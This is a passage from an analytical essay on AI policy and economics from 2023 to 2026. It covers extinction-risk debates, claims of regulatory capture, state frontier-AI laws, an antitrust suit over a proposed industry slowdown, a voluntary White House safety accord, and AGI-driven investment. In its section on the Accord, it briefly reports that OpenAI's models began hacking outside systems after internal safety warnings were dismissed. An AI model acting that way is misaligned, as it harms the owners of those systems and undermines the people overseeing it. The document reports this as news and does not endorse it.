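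So a present harm became a national issue while few people were talking about extinction, which is roughly what the distraction theory predicts. September was a better test because talk of extinction suddenly returned. If such talk drives out other worries, data centres should have faded from the midterm campaign, but in October Heffernan (2026), in *Trump?*, still ranked them above every other election issue. One columnist's judgement is weaker evidence than a count of articles, but it is the opposite of what Lennard feared a month earlier.

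Experts don't seem to be fixated on extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them which three of 24 areas of AI risk worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). A five-year limit favours nearer dangers, so the survey can't show how the same people would rank extinction over a century.

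The effect on funding is harder to judge. Loi and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They took the figure from a 2023 LessWrong post, so it excludes later grants. They also give no total for research on present harms to compare it with.

Even up-to-date totals for both kinds of work wouldn't show that one had taken money from the other, because that depends on what the funders would otherwise have paid for. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for recommending malaria programmes. Without its interest in AI, it might well have paid for more mosquito nets, which wouldn't have helped people studying biased hiring software. Public funding supports AlgorithmWatch's argument better. Its paper also mentions the Alignment Project, a British programme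 that governments help to fund, which works on keeping advanced AI under control. A government could have given the same money to a regulator that investigates discrimination.

Some funding is also hard to classify. For instance, research on whether a chatbot emotionally manipulates its users addresses a present harm and may also help control later systems. Loi and colleagues fear that such research gets less money when long-term questions take up much of the alignment budget. Breaking down that budget by topic would settle this more quickly than comparing two camps.

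Their main example from politics is Max Katz, whom Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy, and the group held nine "Insight Forums" in 2023. The fellowship gave a longtermist funder access to an influential senator, but it doesn't seem to have displaced present harms from the agenda. One forum was about alignment and doomsday scenarios, and others covered workers, elections, privacy and copyright. The laws that legislatures later passed are better evidence of whether present harms were neglected than the list of who took part in the discussions.

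British politicians were divided. The government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, after months of discussion of existential risk. But according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The article argues that the committee's focus on immediate harms also leaves out what AI could do to poorer countries, and notes that Kenya had suffered misinformation campaigns before today's chatbots existed.

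### The charge in reverse

People who worry about the power of advanced AI have begun to say that present harms can be a distraction too. In August 2026, The Atlantic published Rogé Karma's article "Data Centers Are a Distraction". David Wallace-Wells wrote a column with almost the same title, which Karpf quotes in *the data center bankshot*. Wallace-Wells doubts that fighting over where to put data centres will help with the fear that a few technology oligarchs are designing a future that could make many other people obsolete. Karpf partly agrees. He wouldn't put data centres' energy use among his ten greatest concerns about AI, and he calls the local campaigns "an imperfect vessel" for a much broader backlash.

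In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) make a version of the complaint that fits neither camp. They support the local campaigns but worry that data centres distract from the wealth and political influence of AI companies. They call this concentration of wealth and power "society's greatest risk", which ranks it above data centres and, by implication, extinction.

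The reverse claim, that present harms draw attention away from extinction, needs the same kind of evidence, such as a legislator who would have worked on extinction risk if data centres hadn't taken up their time. Brookings describes local fights over data centres as a proxy for wider anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life, which suggests that these fights may instead broaden people's concerns, as when a resident attends a planning meeting about water and starts to form opinions about OpenAI.

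In September 2026, two people who take extinction seriously replied to Gebru. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, a present harm, yet still ranked extinction higher. His is only one case, but it shows that someone can put extinction first and still give up a job over another harm. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued that AI able to improve itself would make the present problems larger. If she is right, surveillance and job losses are early stages of the danger, and people who want to limit them have a reason to care how capable the next systems become. She assumes that self-improving AI is coming, which Gebru disputes.

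Lovely, in *Obsolete*, a 2026 book about the race to replace human workers, treats "an existing harm or existential threat" as a false choice. Vox titled its interview with him "The people who fear AI are wasting time fighting each other". People concerned with present harms and people concerned with extinction do compete for grants and for time in the legislature, but they can also want the same thing for different reasons. When residents block a data centre to protect their water supply, they also deny an AI company computing power it could have used to train a larger model.

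## Have warnings of catastrophe won AI companies favourable laws?

Gebru accuses AI companies of regulatory capture, which means influencing the rules that govern them in their own favour. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries often ask for regulation because it can keep new competitors out. A taxi owner who already holds an expensive licence, for example, has reason to want licences to stay expensive. An industry can also persuade a government to accept promises instead of passing laws, and a company that breaks a promise usually faces no fine.

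People who want stricter rules say AI companies offer voluntary commitments to avoid binding ones. Accelerationists say the companies, with help from safety campaigners, use fear of catastrophe to obtain laws that only a rich company can afford to obey. A single measure could hardly do both, because a voluntary commitment doesn't restrict a company's rivals. So it matters whether the companies have asked for voluntary or binding rules since 2023, and which kind they got.

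### The two accusations

In May 2023, when many technology executives were calling for guardrails on AI, Gebru asked them to spell out what they meant by regulation. Pringle (2023), in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*, quotes her as saying that without external pressure "companies are not just going to self-regulate". In October 2026 she told Democracy Now! that the companies were lobbying for the right to police themselves.

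Marc Andreessen made the opposite charge in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, using an old comparison from economics. American Baptists campaigned for Prohibition because they thought alcohol was wicked, and bootleggers benefited because they could sell it illegally at high prices. Andreessen likens the Baptists to people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers to chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition from start-ups and from open-source developers, who let anyone download their models.

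In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

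Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Sacks was an investor before he joined the White House, so neither is a disinterested judge of rules that might burden start-ups. They could still be right, and anyone can check by reading a law to see whom it applies to.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, worries more about what a frightened government would do. In a 2025 paper he treats AGI as a myth and argues that belief in it invites authoritarian control of computing. An AI model is software that runs on chips, learns from data and reaches its users over a network, so a government determined to stop a rogue superintelligence from appearing anywhere would have to monitor all four. Mueller's worry doesn't depend on AGI being a myth, though. If the danger were real, the same control would be just as intrusive, and a government might decide that it was justified.

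### Altman's licence and Europe's AI Act

The accelerationists' best evidence is Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. He said he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also proposed independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as self-copying. OpenAI led the industry and could have expected to get a licence. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and asked instead for rules on particular uses of AI.

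Altman said the rules should spare start-ups and open-source projects working below the threshold. But a company just below it would have needed the agency's permission to catch up with OpenAI, the kind of barrier Andreessen described three weeks later.

Congress never created the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023. In May 2025 he told a Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" for America's lead if companies needed government approval before they released powerful AI. If he had wanted licensing mainly to keep competitors out, he would have had more reason to want it by then, because DeepSeek had just shown how cheaply a competitor could nearly catch up. He seems to have adjusted to a new president who disliked regulation. The 2023 proposal may still have been insincere, but it is a poor example of a company winning favourable laws by warning of catastrophe.

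OpenAI was meanwhile asking for lighter rules in Europe. In 2022 it sent a document to the European officials writing the AI Act, arguing that a general-purpose system like GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not in itself high-risk, a category that carries strict legal duties. Time published the document in June 2023. The text that the European Parliament approved that year did not automatically put such systems in the high-risk category. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

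Two smaller European companies, the French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha, also lobbied against binding duties for the large models that other products build on. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct for these models instead. The final Act, in force since August 2024, still included binding rules. It places extra duties on models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations does so.

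Small European companies resisted tough rules in the EU's AI Act, as Andreessen's theory predicts. But OpenAI also lobbied against them, whereas the theory predicts that rich American companies would push for such rules. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code to help companies comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral agreed to sign it, and Meta refused.

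### The state laws

American states have done more than Congress. The table lists the four bills that deal most directly with catastrophic risk.

| Bill | Whom it binds | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, means of shutting a model down, yearly outside audits, liability for catastrophic harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
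| SB 53, California | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety plan, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Large developers of the most advanced models | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Signed in July 2026, in force from January 2027 |

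California's SB 1047 tested whether AI companies wanted the rules their warnings implied. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 with the support of groups that campaign on catastrophic risk. It would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government, but no comparable federal bill was close to passing. Andreessen's firm, some academics and some Democratic members of Congress also campaigned against it.

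In July 2024 Anthropic asked for changes that would weaken the bill, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had happened, and Wiener accepted several of them. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Musk backed the bill, although it would have covered his own company, xAI. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies also signed a letter in its favour, against the official position of most of their employers.

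Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Accelerationists had attacked the bill for the opposite reason, arguing that it would crush small developers.

The accelerationists' more careful argument was that the bill could hurt start-ups indirectly. Many start-ups build their products on models that a large company gives away, and Meta was then the biggest American company doing so. If liability made Meta stop, these start-ups would lose their free models, even though the bill's threshold spared them the paperwork.

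SB 53, which Wiener wrote after the veto, avoided most of this problem by dropping the new liability and the audits. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had already accepted European or federal ones, and several technology trade groups opposed the bill. Newsom signed it one year after his veto. The law requires only companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a full safety plan, but smaller companies that train a model with enough computing power still have some duties.

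New York's legislature passed a stronger bill than the one that became law. The original RAISE Act, sponsored by assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. She also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

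Illinois then adopted one of the duties that California had dropped. SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

None of these laws shuts out small competitors as Altman's licence might have. They bind the companies accused of capturing lawmakers, and they place light duties or none on most of those companies' challengers. A start-up that grows past $500 million will have to write a safety plan, but by then it can afford to. The state law that worried smaller companies most was probably Colorado's 2024 act on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, whose sponsors were concerned about discrimination, a present harm. Mueller's prediction has not come true in these states either. SB 1047 came closest, because it would have made operators of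 large computing clusters check who was renting enough power to train a covered model, but Newsom vetoed it.

The California and New York bills existed because of talk of catastrophe, but the companies got the strongest provisions removed before either governor signed. They did this by warning about lost innovation and a patchwork of state laws, which is how most industries argue against regulation.

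### The campaign against the state laws

In March 2025, in a submission to the White House for the government's AI action plan, OpenAI proposed that companies work with the federal government voluntarily and in return get relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. This relief is called pre-emption, which means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. OpenAI's main argument was that state rules would help China catch up. The submission supports Gebru's charge better than any inference from a speech could, because OpenAI asked in writing for voluntary rules to replace binding ones.

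House Republicans soon went further and put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times as "far too blunt" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried again with a defence bill in December and failed. In an executive order, Trump then told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. The order couldn't repeal state laws, and California's took effect three weeks later.

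The companies and their investors also spent money on the 2026 elections. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted a single national AI policy and opposed what it considered restrictive state laws. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress, and some of its advertisements attacked his past work for the data company Palantir rather than his views on AI. Meta funded its own super PACs to influence state elections.

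Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. So the companies financed opposite sides, and most of the money from the industry and its investors went to the side that wanted fewer rules. In 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died. Seven years later he was paying to defeat a politician whose best-known law is about preventing AI catastrophes. Either he had come to think that such laws don't prevent them, or his fear had weakened as his stake in OpenAI grew. Neither explanation fits the theory that executives issue warnings to get regulation.

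Sacks would expect a company trying to buy rules to donate as Anthropic did, but a company that believed its own warnings could be expected to do the same. The rules Anthropic paid to promote would bind Anthropic itself, and Sacks has never shown how having to publish a safety plan would hurt smaller rivals more than Anthropic.

### The slowdown and the antitrust lawsuit

When Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, 2026, he also raised a legal problem. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. An agreement between AI companies to improve AI more slowly could look like an agreement between carmakers to stop improving engines.

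Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated safety talks between the companies, or at least enabled them. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he thought officials wouldn't need to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work.

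Amodei's request is the clearest case of a company citing catastrophe and asking for more lenient treatment under an existing law. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" and set out another way to organise the talks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down.

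That gives Anthropic a possible motive, since a leader keeps its lead if everybody slows down equally. The motive fits Musk and Altman less well, because they were behind and agreed within hours. A private slowdown would also let companies outside the agreement catch up, so it would be a risky way to protect a monopoly. Amodei's suggestion that the government could stay out of the talks deserves more suspicion than the rest of his request. Officials could meet most of the objection by attending the talks and publishing what the companies agreed.

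Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for those services. They say the companies made an illegal agreement when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal, and that subscribers will get less for their money if AI improves more slowly than it would under competition.

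*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees also called on the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. The plaintiffs have to show that such statements amount to an agreement. Competitors can say similar things in public without promising each other anything, although antitrust lawyers sometimes treat public signals as evidence of a promise.

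The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. Nick Rowley, their lead lawyer, said AI "will quickly spin out of human control and could kill us all" if the companies control safety through private agreements.

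Rowley's remark counts against the view that talk of extinction always helps the companies. He used their warning to argue that they couldn't be trusted with the problem, and he wanted a court to stop them from handling it among themselves. The warnings led to a lawsuit against the companies within a week, and they also annoyed President Trump. According to Fortune, he used social media to reject the calls for regulation, described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", and asked why the industry's leaders would want to be regulated.

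### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump hosted the same executives and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" for the most advanced models. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the layers as technical controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by each company's board.

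Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which in practice means no court will enforce it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves", and presents the document as Washington's answer to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reported the same day, in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, that the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

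Gebru's description of self-regulation can therefore be taken literally, because the president used almost the same words as praise. One weakness of self-policing is that an internal safety team can protect the public only if executives listen to it. The New York Times reported on an example that afternoon. As Basu relates, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

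Voluntary commitments don't always take the place of law. They can lead to binding rules, though those rules may not last unless Congress passes them. President Biden obtained commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described Biden's executive order as building on those commitments. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but Trump cancelled it with a signature on his first day back in office.

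The signatories disagree with the administration about what kind of promise this is. The Accord mentions future "laws or regulations", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks treated the matter as settled and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

The Accord has probably made a federal AI law less urgent rather than replaced one, because Trump had already rejected regulation before he invited the executives. A member of Congress who doesn't want to vote on AI can now say that the companies have promised to hire auditors. The administration can also argue that state laws interfere with a national arrangement, which did not exist before the Accord. That is close to the trade OpenAI proposed in March 2025.

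Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the government's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October. The task force met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on some deadlines, which the Accord had lacked. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place for those controls.

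These dates make the Accord easier to check, because a company that hasn't hired an auditor by New Year's Day will have trouble hiding it. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will choose the auditors and set the internal standards. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review their compliance.

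Companies choose their financial auditors too, but the law requires those audits, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a board to inspect the audit firms. No comparable body oversees auditors under the Accord. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes sue a company that deceives its customers about its practices, but a promise to aim for a meeting gives it very little to enforce. Illinois will have a stronger system from 2028, when the law will require audits of large developers.

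Who runs the task force also matters to the charge of capture. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs include Scott Kupor, who was for years a managing partner at Andreessen's firm, and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump put in charge of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. Kupor's old firm has spent heavily to prevent strict AI laws, and he now helps oversee the arrangement that exists without them. Ferguson matters for a different reason, which is that he has experience enforcing antitrust law and was present when six competitors discussed safety at the December meeting. That meeting has not produced a waiver for the companies, but it was closer to the mediated conversation Amodei had asked for than anything in September.

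On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a change announced in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term covers even a program that sorts tax forms. Trump was celebrating the technology, and earlier that day he had vowed not to "stifle" something he expects to outdo the Industrial Revolution. Two days later, Gebru accused technology executives of marketing their systems as superintelligent, a label the government was by then using for all AI.

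The companies did get the lenient federal treatment that Gebru describes, but fear of extinction doesn't explain it well. The president who granted it thinks the fear is a conspiracy. He acted out of hope for abundance and a wish to stay ahead of China, which both belong to the optimistic half of the story. Frightening news did contribute, since there might have been no Accord without the hacking incidents and the September alarm. If so, the warnings replaced an absence of federal rules with weak promises, which is a small step towards regulation.

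### Anthropic's proposal for a binding law

In November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and some control over the pace of the most advanced AI. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic had already begun working with some, and Amodei said it had taken first steps towards adopting the other elements voluntarily.

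A company that only wanted to police itself would have stopped at the Accord, so Amodei's proposal is evidence against applying Gebru's charge to Anthropic without qualification. But proposing a law that the president is unlikely to sign carries little risk. The law would also let Anthropic keep building AI. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that democracies mustn't let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

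Speed limits come closer to what Andreessen and Mueller fear than anything else the companies have proposed since Altman's licence. To enforce one, officials would have to know how much computing power each developer was using to improve its models, and for what. A limit on the leaders alone would help their challengers, but a limit on everyone could freeze the companies' ranking at the time, with Anthropic near the top. Amodei admits part of this difficulty when he writes that his strategy of leading by example works better for the company in front, but that being in front also speeds up the field. Whether his law would entrench Anthropic depends mostly on who sets the limit and whether a smaller company can grow under it, details that Congress would have to write.

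## Has the promise of AGI concentrated money and control?

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first of the major AI labs to sell its shares on the stock market. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (2026). This was the largest first share sale ever, exceeding the record of about $75 billion set in June by SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) lists the next largest as the chipmaker SK Hynix, at $26.5 billion, and the oil company Saudi Aramco, at $25.6 billion.

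Investors have put an extraordinary amount of money into a few companies that promise AGI. It is hard to show that they invested because of that promise, since the same companies also have fast-growing sales.

### Where the money goes

Anthropic will pass much of the money it raises to other large companies. In a November 2 filing, it reported about $895.4 billion in signed purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business alone. Google also owns shares in Anthropic and makes a competing model, Gemini, so it earns money if either company's models succeed.

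Ortutay reports that about $70 billion of the total falls due within twelve months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or roughly $68 billion a year, so it has promised to spend slightly more on computing than its customers currently pay it. It has plenty of cash for now, but it can't sustain this spending without growing or raising more money.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI, and planned to spend far more in 2026. AI developers don't publish comparable figures for the computing power each controls, so outsiders can only estimate their shares. But their contracts show which companies they depend on. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing power from companies that were already giants before ChatGPT was released.

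### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to warn buyers about anything that could make the shares lose value. Anthropic's warnings take up about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page filing, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a disaster. It also warned that AI could "concentrate power and wealth" within and between countries, which is close to what Anthropic's critics say.

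Critics who think AI companies use fear as marketing could cite the risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives their length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. But lawyers also have a reason to include every risk they can think of, because shareholders who lose money will find it harder to claim that the company hid a risk it had disclosed. The same warnings could therefore have come from a company that feared its technology, wanted to advertise its power, or was following legal advice.

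In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who takes extinction risk seriously, complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. He thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission but "sound as much as possible like a normal company". If executives had believed that talk of doom sold shares, they would presumably have made more of it.

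The influence of the hopeful narrative is easier to trace. Mowshowitz identifies Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. According to the November 2 filing, the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its safety policy. Investors were therefore buying shares in a company whose plan depends on something like the process Bostrom described.

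That plan is in tension with the legal limits on the speed of AI development that Amodei proposed the same month. Mowshowitz's explanation is that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Investors who buy the shares are therefore betting partly on the race that Amodei wants governments to restrain.

None of this deterred buyers. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share and ended up charging more. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had raised the possibility that some investors would pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Any such discount was too small to stop the price from rising above the planned range, but nobody can observe what investors would have paid for an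 ordinary company with the same sales and no mission.

### A definition of AGI worth $100 billion

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its biggest early investor, also referred to AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, the two companies agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not extend to AGI, and that OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when AGI had been reached. The clause was supposed to prevent one corporation from controlling a technology meant for everyone.

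A later agreement made the threshold for AGI much harder to reach. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* points out that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

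Hanna and Bender use this agreement to argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the "economic arrangements" of the people trying to build it. They are right about this definition, but the contract is poor evidence that the promise of AGI attracted Microsoft's money. Microsoft was paying for rights to whatever OpenAI made before AGI, and those rights would end when AGI arrived, so a high threshold protected what it had paid for. The clause does show how a commitment to the public became weaker in negotiation. The commitment could take effect only once OpenAI had a system that could earn enough for it to pay its first investors everything it owed them.

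OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI. The clause was no longer in effect by April 2026, when Willison wrote about its history.

### OpenAI's new form

OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 but capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most a hundred times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI also warned investors to think of their investment as something like a donation, because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

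In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to give up this arrangement because its mission again required more capital than it had imagined, and investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity". In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, but could cut its contribution if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

OpenAI originally planned to end the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped this plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Under the deal completed that October, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The deal also removed the caps on profit.

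OpenAI's leaders used its mission to justify raising more money on terms investors liked. But the attorneys general could also use the mission against them, because a charity has to keep to its stated purpose in a way that an ordinary company doesn't. Without the original promise to humanity, no public official would have had much say in how OpenAI reorganised itself.

The end of the caps is the clearest loss to the public. If the caps had stayed and OpenAI had become as valuable as its leaders predicted, the non-profit would eventually have owned nearly all the value above them. Now it owns about a quarter of the company and has a right to more shares if the share price rises enormously.

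Investors who insisted on removing the caps may have taken the possibility of a gigantic payoff seriously, since a limit of a hundred times their money wouldn't affect investors who expected to make five times. But later investors had lower caps, and they also wanted ordinary shares that they could eventually sell on the stock market, so greed for post-AGI profits is only part of the explanation.

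### Money that follows sales

*The AGI Mythology*, the chapter quoted earlier from the AI Now Institute's 2025 report, claims that AGI has a "market-preserving function". It argues that investors keep paying for the computing power the largest developers depend on because companies insist that AGI is always just ahead.

Will Douglas Heaven made a bolder version of the argument in MIT Technology Review in October 2025. He compared AGI to a conspiracy theory and argued that belief in it had taken over an entire industry and was helping to prop it up. He also argued that the idea is so flexible that believers can explain away any missed date for AGI's arrival.

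If belief in AGI were the main support for investment, investment should weaken when belief does. Belief may have weakened in August 2025, two months before Heaven's article, when OpenAI released GPT-5, many users found it disappointing, and Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". Yet in September and October, OpenAI announced some of the largest computing deals ever made. This is only weak evidence against Heaven's argument, because a few weeks of disappointment among users may not have affected the investors and suppliers whose belief mattered.

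Anthropic's sales suggest a simpler explanation, which is that customers find Claude useful. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. About 250 customers were each paying it more than $10 million a year, Rijo reports, and its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that a typical group of existing customers was spending nine times as much as a year before. A grand promise might persuade a company to try Claude, but it doesn't explain well why companies that had already used it would increase their spending so much.

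An investor could justify the share price on fairly ordinary assumptions, without any opinion about superintelligence, provided that growth continues. The $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, which had grown by 47% since the previous quarter. If revenue kept growing at that rate for another year, annualized revenue would pass $310 billion, and the same valuation would be less than five times that amount.

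But no company can grow like that for long by selling the same product to the same people. Growth had already slowed sharply from the quarter before, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it had to rent $5 billion of computing power at short notice. Mills notes that customers can reduce their use fairly quickly, while some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. To justify $895 billion in commitments, Anthropic needs its models to do much more of the work that people now do. The investor's ordinary bet on growth therefore starts to resemble a bet on AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, though not on a machine god.

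### Bubbles and economies of scale

In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, an interview from June 2026, the writer Cory Doctorow complains that too many people treat bubbles as "an ideological thing, instead of a material thing". He explains that investors pay more for a company that is still growing, because a share is a claim on future earnings. Once a company has reached nearly everyone who might buy its product, growth stops and the share price can collapse. Executives who receive much of their pay in shares then lose a fortune, and the company can no longer use highly priced stock to buy other companies. Executives therefore need a convincing account of where the next growth will come from.

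Meta is a good example of a company that needed a growth story first and then chose AGI from those available. In 2021, when its social networks already reached billions of people, it renamed itself after the metaverse, a proposed virtual world, and it spent tens of billions of dollars on the project. Investors grew tired of that story, and the company later turned to personal superintelligence.

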